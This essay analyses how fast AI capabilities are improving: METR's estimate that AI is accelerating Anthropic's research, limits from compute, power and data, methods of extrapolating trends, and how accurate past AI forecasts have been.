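Anthropic's employees report productivity gains much larger than a doubling. In informal Slack polls, those who used the company's most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, the figure was about half that.

METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Respondents had put little effort into them, and METR (2026) had already found in its survey work that people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions. In METR's 2025 trial, developers thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. METR (2026) has since acknowledged that people who refuse to work without AI may gain much more from it than the developers in its trials, and Anthropic's staff are probably more like the people who refuse.

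Even if the figure of 12 is accurate for the work that AI helps with, research as a whole can speed up much less. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI makes 60 days of the work 12 times as fast. Those 60 days shrink to 5, but the other 40 don't change. The project now takes 45 days, which is about 2.2 times as fast. The 40 days might include waiting for experiments to run, deciding which results to believe and agreeing on what to try next.

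The same calculation shows what would have to change for progress to go much faster.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That work is 6 times as fast | That work is 12 times as fast | That work takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 times overall | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |
| 80% | 3.0 times | 3.75 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 4.8 times | 7.7 times | 20 times |

If AI helps with only 60% of the work, increasing its speedup on that portion from sixfold to 12-fold makes the work as a whole just 11% faster. Extending AI's help from 60% to 80% of the work would increase overall speed far more. A doubling in employees' estimates of their own productivity is therefore poor evidence that the company's progress has doubled again.

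AI can also increase people's speed more than the value of their work, and METR asks about the two separately in its survey of AI users. Someone who can make a chart in five minutes instead of an hour may make 12 charts where one would have been enough. They are 12 times as fast at making charts, but the extra 11 may teach the team very little.

The amount of code that people write has a similar problem. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added eight times as much code per day to the company's shared codebase as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), the METR researcher who led the original time-horizon paper, worked out what this implies for researcher uplift, the increase in a researcher's total useful output. He tried several standard economic models, and all implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled that output. Others at METR disagree with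 his assumptions and conclusion, and he notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person has.

Kwa's result depends on AI-assisted code being as good and as concise as the older code. In a simple model where coding makes up 40% of the work, research output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power 0.4. Eight times as much code then gives 8^0.4, or 2.3, times as much research. If AI uses twice as many lines to do the same job, the useful amount of code has grown only fourfold, and research output is multiplied by only 4^0.4, or 1.7.

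If AI makes a company's researchers twice as productive, the company should usually expect its models to improve less than twice as fast. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, and if that does not grow with their output, they will have more ideas than they can test.

### Could something else explain the acceleration?

Anthropic has had rapidly growing amounts of money to spend. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 he covers. Companies can use revenue to hire researchers and buy data and computing power, which would all speed up research even if AI did none of it. METR's confident statement about computing power concerns only training, so extra spending on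 experiments could still account for some of the acceleration.

But fast growth in spending doesn't by itself explain why progress sped up. Todd estimates that Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year over the longer term, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI. If Anthropic's spending has grown at the same steady rate, that can explain why it improves quickly. But for it to improve twice as fast after October 2025 as before, spending or some other input must have started growing faster. METR saw headcount figures and still guessed that AI was the main cause, though outsiders can't check how it reached that guess.

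Revenue also creates a feedback loop. Better models attract more customers, whose payments buy the computing power to train better models. AI would be contributing to its own development here too, but through sales rather than by doing research. This loop depends on customers' budgets and on how quickly other companies can make chips and build data centres, so it can't speed up as suddenly as research might.

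Anthropic may also have been catching up with its competitors. Suppose the best models in the industry gain 14 index points every year, while one company gains 10 a year for two years and falls 8 points further behind. In the third year it hires experienced people, adopts methods others have already proved, and gains 19 points. Its pace is now 1.9 times what it was, although the industry's best models have not sped up.

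METR's own data give this explanation some support. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that the figures for Anthropic's earlier progress may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. If 1.4 is the better estimate and AI causes 80% of the speed-up, AI alone makes progress about 1.3 times as fast as before.

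Catching up is a weaker explanation for the most recent months, because Anthropic already had the best model on METR's time horizon by January 2026, and a company in the lead has fewer proven methods to copy. But a slow start can still make the earlier rate too low, which makes the acceleration look larger for as long as METR uses that rate for comparison.

A new training method could also have sped up progress. Epoch AI found that progress since 2023 was best described by two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance, followed by improvement at two to three times the earlier pace. This change began in 2024, when AI could help researchers much less than it can now. Progress can therefore speed up greatly without a strong feedback loop.

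Reasoning models probably don't explain much of METR's result, because the earlier period in its comparison already includes about a year of them. Some later discovery might explain more, and it would then matter how much AI helped to make that discovery. That information would be in the research records that Anthropic removed from the report.

Public data show no second acceleration across the industry. Epoch's index has risen at a roughly steady rate since 2024. This could be partly because companies aren't releasing their best models, and other developers may gain less from AI than Anthropic does. But if research at all the leading companies stays twice as fast and their release delays stop growing, the public index will eventually rise faster too.

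### How strong is the loop?

Even if METR is right about both the acceleration and its cause, the loop is probably not yet self-sustaining. In the simple model at the start of this section, a ratio of about 0.4 between successive gains makes progress 1.7 times as fast. At the high end of METR's range, where AI's contribution makes progress 2.6 times as fast, the ratio is about 0.6, still well below the 1 needed for a self-sustaining loop.

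This calculation assumes that each gain has already had its full effect. Anthropic's newest models had been available to its staff for a few months at most, and the research they helped with may not have reached any finished model by October. If so, the true ratio is higher. But it is lower if AI has given research a one-off boost that will fade as the easy improvements run out. One year of data isn't enough to tell which is the case.

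The effect of the ratio also grows as it approaches 1. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.8 would take progress from 1.7 times the old rate to five times. AI could raise the ratio that much by going from helping with part of the research to doing most of it, so the first signs of independent contributions matter more than a further increase in the speedup people report.

METR looked for anything that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, including limits on data, computing power for training and experiments, and room for better algorithms. It found no evidence of a significant bottleneck and concluded that there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration. However, its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in its assessment.

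Anthropic's public statements have tended to be more cautious than the evidence inside the company. In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the company put its central estimate just below 2 in a private version, where it considered that estimate more likely too high than too low but a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The measurements are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so "not yet" gave readers a misleading idea of how far away that level was. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

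The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for how much AI accelerates research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. After reading her colleagues' study, Cotra went further and said Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

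McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that was hard to state exactly. He promised that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands against its safety policy. Yearly figures for experiment spending and staff numbers would be especially useful to include, because they would show whether those inputs also began to grow faster after October 2025. These figures would reveal much less about Anthropic's methods than the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's report.

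## How far can a trend in technology be extended?

Most forecasts of AI start by extending a past trend. Other technologies give some evidence of how well that works. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested this method on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer.

### How forecast errors grow with distance

Farmer and Lafond start from a general form of Moore's law, in which a technology's cost falls by about the same percentage every year. Real costs fall less smoothly, so they treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. If *y* is this year's value, next year's is

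*y* + *μ* + *n*

where *μ* is the drift, or average yearly change, and *n* is a random shock. Shocks have lasting effects. If a shortage makes solar panels 10% dearer than expected this year, the best guess is that they will stay 10% above the old trend line. A forecaster should therefore start from the latest cost, even if it lies off the line.

A forecast *t* years ahead can go wrong in two ways. First, the shocks of those years add up, which contributes an amount proportional to *t* to the variance of the error. Second, the forecaster has only an estimate of the drift, from *m* past yearly changes. A mistake in the drift repeats every year, so its contribution grows as *t*², though more data makes it smaller. The total variance is proportional to

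*t* + *t*²/*m*

With six past changes, the variance of the forecast error is about ten times as large six years ahead as one year ahead (12 compared with 1.17, in relative terms). The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it is about 3.2 times as large. These errors are in the logarithm, so if forecasts one year ahead are typically wrong by a factor of 1.2, forecasts six years ahead will typically be wrong by a factor of 1.2 to the power 3.2, or about 1.8.

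To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts of technology costs from past dates, each using only the five most recent yearly changes and looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Unusually fast or slow progress in one year tended to continue into the next. Once they allowed for this, the model matched the errors well. Beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

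Farmer and Lafond's test makes extrapolation look better than it is because they selected technologies using the whole record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over that record, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six formulas for forecasting costs, using data on 62 technologies. The best forecasts came from Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles. Moore's law, which depends only on time, was almost as accurate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts.

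Moore's law and Wright's law perform alike because production of almost every technology in the data grew roughly exponentially. Their predictions differ only when that growth rate changes. If production growth slowed, costs would keep falling at the same rate under Moore's law but would fall more slowly under Wright's law. AI presents the same difficulty because capability and the computing power behind it have grown exponentially together, so it is hard to tell from the record how capability would change if growth in computing power slowed.

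### Why AI capability is harder to extrapolate than cost

Cost can be measured in a stable unit, since an inflation-adjusted dollar per watt means much the same in 2010 and 2020. The steps on a capability scale may be unequal, as Lewis argued. METR's short record also includes an apparent change of pace in 2024, whereas the random walk model assumes a constant average pace.

AI is also improving much faster than any technology in the cost data. The fastest of those was DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by about 57% a year. A time horizon that grows tenfold a year is changing almost three times as fast on a logarithmic scale. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. If that pattern extended to tenfold growth, a typical yearly shock would multiply or divide the time horizon by about six. METR's horizons have been much steadier than that, so the pattern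 probably doesn't extend to AI. If it doesn't, we have no tested error formula for AI.

### How much the doubling time matters

Suppose the best models have a 50% horizon of 40 hours, as METR's November update implies, and we want to know when they will reach 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. That is a 50-fold increase, which takes about 5.6 doublings (log₂ 50).

| Doubling time | Wait for 80-hour tasks | Wait for 2,000-hour tasks | Date, counting from November 2026 |
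|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 20 months | July 2028 |
| 5 months | 5 months | 28 months | March 2029 |
| 7 months | 7 months | 39 months | February 2030 |

METR's data support both the shortest and the longest of these doubling times, depending on the starting year. The choice moves the projected date for 80-hour tasks by only about three months, but the date for year-long tasks by 19 months.

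It is also unclear what such a long horizon would mean. METR asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person who gets normal feedback from a manager, or one who works entirely alone. None of its January tasks involved repeated exchanges with a person, so METR couldn't use them to answer that question.

### Why different curves fit the same data

The calculation above assumes that growth stays exponential. The table below uses invented numbers to compare exponential growth with two other curves. One is S-shaped, with a ceiling of 100 hours. The other is faster than exponential, with each doubling taking 8% less time than the one before.

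| Period | S-shaped | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 hours | 1.0 hours | 1.0 hours |
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 8.4 | 8.0 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 45 | 64 | 100 |
| 8 | 78 | 256 | about 1,060 |
| 10 | 94 | 1,024 | about 28,600 |

Up to period 4, both of the other curves stay within 11% of the exponential. METR's intervals for single models are much wider, so a reader couldn't distinguish the curves from five measurements like these. By period 10, the highest forecast is about 300 times the lowest.

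*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* shows that four curves fitted METR's January results about equally well but gave different forecasts of when AI would be able to do one-month tasks. The exponential put this in September 2028, and two faster curves put it in November 2027 and January 2028. The fourth curve, which levels off, almost never reached one-month tasks. In a reply, someone at METR suggested that results back to 2019 would favour the exponential and a slightly faster curve. When the analyst added the older models, the four curves still fitted about equally well.

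In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-curve to METR's time-horizon data and found that growth had passed its steepest point in June 2025 (*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*). A simple S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its steepest point. The best horizons METR measured around then were 94 minutes for o3 and 138 minutes for GPT-5, so the curve implied a ceiling of roughly four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which their data did not include, was already above that. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours.

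Their S-curve had much smaller errors than METR's exponential on past data, but that comparison was misleading because they measured errors in minutes. A 30% miss is about 41 minutes for GPT-5 and less than 2 minutes for the first GPT-4, so the fit depended almost entirely on the newest models. METR's method treats equal percentage errors alike. The S-curve also had an extra parameter, which can improve the fit to past data without improving forecasts. Nagy and colleagues found that a formula combining Moore's and Wright's laws fitted past costs well but forecast badly.

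Ge and colleagues acknowledged these limits and said they meant to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. Their second model, which is more useful, treats capability as the product of several technologies, each with its own S-curve. As one levels off, the next takes over, and the product can keep growing roughly exponentially until the last one levels off. On this view, a long exponential trend depends on new breakthroughs, and the trend alone doesn't show when they will run out.

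Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* accepts that exponential growth must end but objects to assuming that it is ending now. In one of its examples, energy forecasters predicted year after year that the growth of solar power would level off, but it continued. Airspeed records, by contrast, rose with each new kind of engine but leveled off at about 3,500 km/h, when nobody had enough reason to pay for something faster.

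The essay recommends Lindy's law for a trend that nobody understands. Under this rule, the median remaining life of a trend equals its age, and a trend that has lasted *T* years has a *t*/(*T* + *t*) chance of ending within another *t* years. For AI progress since 2019, that gives a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years. But the estimate depends on when the trend began. If we count only the faster growth since 2024, the trend is about two and a half years old, and the chance rises to 44%. The rule is a reasonable default, but we know enough about the inputs to AI progress to improve on it.

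Growth could also become faster than exponential. An AI that could do everything people can do would succeed at tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite. An exponential never reaches infinity, so at some point the doublings would have to come faster. METR considers this a good argument but says there is little data on how much faster the doublings would come.

Small changes in the assumed growth pattern can have large effects on a forecast. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* describes a well-known forecasting model in which a single parameter sets how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last. Changing it from 0.92 to 1, which is ordinary exponential growth, moves the predicted arrival of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045.

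Testing how well curves predict data left out of the fit is a better way to compare them than measuring how closely they match the data they were fitted to. In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to early results and checked how well each predicted later ones. Separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models usually did best, but several accelerating curves also did well, so Epoch couldn't settle on a precise growth rate.

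### Can computing power keep growing?

The strongest reason to expect a slowdown is that AI progress has depended on inputs that can't grow at their present rates forever. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 and that training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how slower growth in computing power would affect AI time horizons. In their model, a system's time horizon depends on its training compute (the amount of calculation used to train it) and the quality of its algorithms. Improving algorithms requires experiments, which also need compute. Since horizons and compute had both grown at constant rates, the model implies that their growth rates are proportional. If compute growth halves on a logarithmic scale,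 horizon growth halves too. Using OpenAI's own projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, they estimated that AI systems would reach 50% success on one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029.

According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If training compute slowed from fivefold annual growth to that rate, it would grow 57% as fast on a logarithmic scale. By the same rule, a doubling time of 3.6 months would become 6.3 months, and the wait for year-long tasks would rise from 20 months to about 36.

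But that rule has already failed once, when horizon growth sped up around 2024 without a matching rise in the growth of training compute. The model also assumes that research is limited by compute and not by human or AI labor, so it rules out feedback in which AI systems doing research improve algorithms without more chips. The model is therefore a good guide to the direction of the effect, but probably not to its size.

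### Money, power and data

Big technology companies are still increasing their capital spending quickly. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies expect to invest $720–740 billion over the full year. The research firm TrendForce expects investment by nine large cloud companies to rise 106% in 2026 and 60% in 2027 (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*).

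Spending that grows by 60% a year can't support training costs that grow 3.5-fold a year for long. Over three years, the first would rise about fourfold and the second 43-fold, so training would have to take up about ten times its present share of that spending. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* shows that leading AI companies can increase their share of computing capacity for a while, though it can't exceed 100%. Epoch expects OpenAI and Anthropic to increase their capacity about fourfold in another year.

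Investors may also lose patience. Free cash flow, the money a company has left after running costs and investment, fell from a combined $36.4 billion at Google, Meta and Amazon in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $45.2 billion a year later, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, citing the Financial Times. The big four lost about $900 billion in market value after reporting their results. Demand is strong, however. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that revenue from Google's cloud business more than doubled in a year. The companies can also raise outside money, so a fall in share prices alone needn't end the expansion.

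Electricity may be a harder limit. The largest AI data centres now need almost a gigawatt, enough to power about a million American homes. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, an Epoch report from 2024, concluded that power would probably run short first, followed by the capacity to make chips. It judged that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations would likely be possible by 2030.

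The training run that Epoch judged likely to be possible would be about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's in 2022, using the GPT-4 estimate in *Slowdown After 2028*. If training grew fivefold a year from GPT-4, it would reach that size in 2028. *Slowdown After 2028* puts growth in the raw power of the largest training systems at only about 3.55-fold a year. At that rate, training would reach the same size in 2029. Continuing at either rate to the end of 2030 would take training well past what Epoch judged likely to be possible.

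Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives the example of Meta's Hyperion data centre, which will need more than 1.5 gigawatts and was expected to take four to five years. A major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years. Companies must therefore commit money long before they know how good the next models will be. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft has already cut its planned investment for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered computing capacity late.

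Data is the most uncertain limit. The supply of human-written text grows slowly, and *Slowdown After 2028* argues that this decade's training will use up much of the useful text. Companies have responded by training on model-generated text and on tasks that a computer can check. Researchers keep finding new ways around the shortage, but nobody knows how long they will continue to succeed.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* examined trends in compute, investment, data, hardware and energy and found that all of them could feasibly continue to 2030. They will continue only if companies decide that the growth is worth the cost. There is little sign that a slowdown in these inputs has begun, but one seems more likely than not before 2030, because several of them would have to keep growing together.

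### New methods and deliberate pauses

A new training method can make AI progress faster than the past trend. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that extrapolation can't predict breakthroughs or plateaus. The reasoning models of 2024 were such a breakthrough. A forecast made in the summer of 2024 by extending the earlier trend would have been too low on most measures by the end of 2025, even if the estimate of that trend had been perfect.

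New methods can also run into limits. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Toby Ord argues that steady gains have come from exponentially growing inputs. He thinks adding computing power is already bringing less useful improvement in pretraining, and that the same will soon be true of reinforcement learning and of letting models reason for longer. He accepts that further methods may take over, making the long-term trend a series of S-curves. His argument is a good reason to expect progress from each method to slow, but we can't tell from it whether another method will arrive in time.

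Forecasts often leave out the causes of a trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) extended a trend in combined benchmark scores to forecast a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The paper notes that its method ignores what drives the trend. So even though the interval's upper end is more than ten times its lower end, it leaves out much of the uncertainty about inputs and new methods.

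Governments or companies could also slow progress on purpose. If training paused and then resumed at the old pace, later milestones would be delayed by the length of the pause. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a six-month pause would leave the best horizon about a third as long as it would otherwise be, and AI would reach year-long tasks in 26 months instead of 20. A return to seven-month doublings would delay that milestone by about 19 months, even without a pause.

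A pause would have less effect if data centres kept growing and researchers kept finding better algorithms during it, because the next training run would then produce a larger jump. It would also have less effect if only one company paused.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Even when average capability follows a smooth trend, a particular ability may seem to appear suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so it could not have been predicted by extending the smaller models' results. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models across a wide range of sizes scored close to zero, but scores rose sharply once training used more than about 2 × 10²² operations. If dangerous abilities appeared the same way, tests on today's models might give no warning of them.

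Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten digits and the model gets each digit right independently with the same probability.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
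| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model improves steadily in the first column, while the second column stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, its improvement became smooth. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

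Their explanation accounts for many of the jumps, but the jumps still matter. Someone who needs a correct sum gains nothing from nine correct digits out of ten, so the ability to get the whole sum right does arrive quickly. Partial credit gives advance warning, because a rise from 60% to 80% accuracy per digit shows that the ability is coming while most complete answers are still wrong.

The same arithmetic applies to long tasks. A model that succeeds at each step 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row. At 99.5%, it has an even chance of completing 138. Small gains in reliability can therefore greatly increase the length of the tasks a model completes, although the earlier comparison with METR's data showed that assuming a constant failure rate is too simple.

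Later research has had mixed success at predicting specific abilities. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto compared about 100 public models and found that several supposedly emergent abilities followed smooth S-curves, which they could predict from weaker models. But in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho collected existing results and found predictable improvement in only 39% of cases.

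Scores on multiple-choice tests are especially hard to predict. Schaeffer and colleagues explained in a second paper, in 2024, that a model's score depends on how likely it thinks the wrong options are, as well as the right one. As models grow, those probabilities can rise on some questions and fall on others. So a forecaster who knows how fast the model's general predictions are improving may still misjudge its score on a particular test.

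Average performance over many tasks is easier to predict than performance on a single task, because jumps on different tasks happen at different times and partly even out. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, over about a 10,000-fold range of compute. The line flattened somewhat at the top, and they estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks, so they did not treat the result as decisive. A forecaster may therefore have good reason to expect next year's models to handle tasks several times as long, without being able to say which ones.

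## How accurate have forecasts of AI been?

The best-known failed forecasts about AI overestimated progress. In the last five years, though, researchers have begun to collect forecasts and score them against results, and most of the large errors on benchmarks have been underestimates.

### Steinhardt's contest on benchmark scores

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks. The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that pays people according to how accurate their probabilities are. One benchmark, MATH, consists of competition problems, and the best system at the time solved 6.9% of them. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022) compares the first forecasts with the results on 30 June 2022.

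| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher than forecast |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower than forecast |

The MATH and MMLU results were far above the range that the forecasters thought likely, so the forecasts were overconfident as well as too low. Hypermind's interface may have contributed to the overconfidence, because it limited how much uncertainty people could express. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, for forecasts without that limit. The MATH score in 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

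Steinhardt suspects that most machine learning researchers would have done even worse. He was surprised in 2021 that the forecasters expected models to score more than 50% on MATH by 2025, and at least one person had told his group the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond models' abilities.

The MATH forecast of 12.7% was too low only because Google released its Minerva result on the day the question closed, raising the best score from about 7% to 50.3%. If Google had released it a day later, the forecast would have been too high. A forecast for a single date can therefore be a poor test of whether someone understands the trend.

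Forecasters did better in the second year. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* compares the forecasts Steinhardt registered in July 2022 with the results in June 2023. The MATH score, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU score was at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than he did, while Hypermind's forecasters were again much too low on MMLU. Steinhardt thinks experts do better when they write down probabilities and have some incentive to be right than when they talk informally. But this evidence comes from only two questions, and everyone had just seen Minerva's jump.

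### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were experts in fields such as AI, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of predicting events. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, shows the chances they gave to four AI outcomes that had come true by mid-2025.

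| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score that models reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score that models reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score that models reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% scored 0.95 on the Brier scale and the experts' 8.6% scored 0.84, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

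These four results are weaker evidence than they look, because all of them depended on how fast language models improved. However, the forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

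Across all 38 questions with known answers, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but still did not beat extending the trend. These simple rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

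### The expert panel on 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group of specialists, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In November and December 2025, it asked them to forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

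The experts were clearly wrong on this question, but the result is a noisy measure of progress. The test had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the four best earlier models had solved one problem each, and three different problems in total. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more of the 15 about 5% of the time. When many models take such a short test, one may well score high by luck. The forecasters should have allowed for that, since they were predicting the highest score.

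The panel may also have been too cautious about mathematics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. That is about 6% a year if the chance is the same every year. About a year later, Alpöge used Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. One early success can't show that the 60% forecast was wrong, but few of these experts can have expected one by 2026.

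### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Cotra's January 2026 forecast of a 24-hour time horizon also looks slightly too low. METR's November figure for the best public models is about 40 hours, which is 0.7 doublings higher, or less than three months of progress at the current rate.

Cotra's revised forecast may turn out to be further off than her original one. In March she guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, which is 1.3 doublings above the November figure. The comparison isn't exact, because she was guessing about the kind of software tasks METR used at the time, and METR has since added more open-ended ones. Unreleased models may also have longer horizons. Still, forecasters can overshoot when they change a forecast sharply after one surprising result.

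Cotra gave five tasks an 80% chance in January. For each, she also named a harder task in the same field and gave it a 20% chance. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, gives her verdicts as of 13 August.

| Field | Task with an 80% chance | Verdict | Task with a 20% chance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
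| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video from one paragraph | Close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
| Making games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper that a top journal could publish | Ambiguous |

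If Cotra's probabilities are right, AI should complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of the year. The August verdicts fit that well. Cotra thought AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead. It was unclear whether AI could write the journal paper, because it had proved new theorems but several people who replied to her said it might not explain them well enough.

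The scoring has weaknesses that would affect any list like this. Cotra relied heavily on two AI models to check the evidence, and their assessments differed on some tasks. She also chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which she notes makes them easier for AI than most work.

An older forecast of hers shows how one wrong input can make a careful model inaccurate. In 2020 she estimated when AI might become transformative from growth in spending, cheaper computing and better algorithms. A retrospective quoted by a reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that she had been close on spending and the price of computing, but had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a 3.7-fold improvement and 200% a year to a 243-fold one. Her 30% figure came mainly from a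 study of an old image-recognition task on which researchers had already made the easy improvements.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Many predictions from AI's earlier history failed in the opposite direction.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1958 | A computer will be world chess champion | 1968 | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
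| Herbert Simon, 1965 | Machines will be able to do any work a person can do | 1985 | They still can't |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | AI will do better than radiologists, so hospitals should stop training them | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | Hospitals are still training and hiring them |
| Ford, 2016 | Ford will have driverless cars in large-scale ride services | 2021 | Ford closed Argo AI, its self-driving partner, in 2022 |
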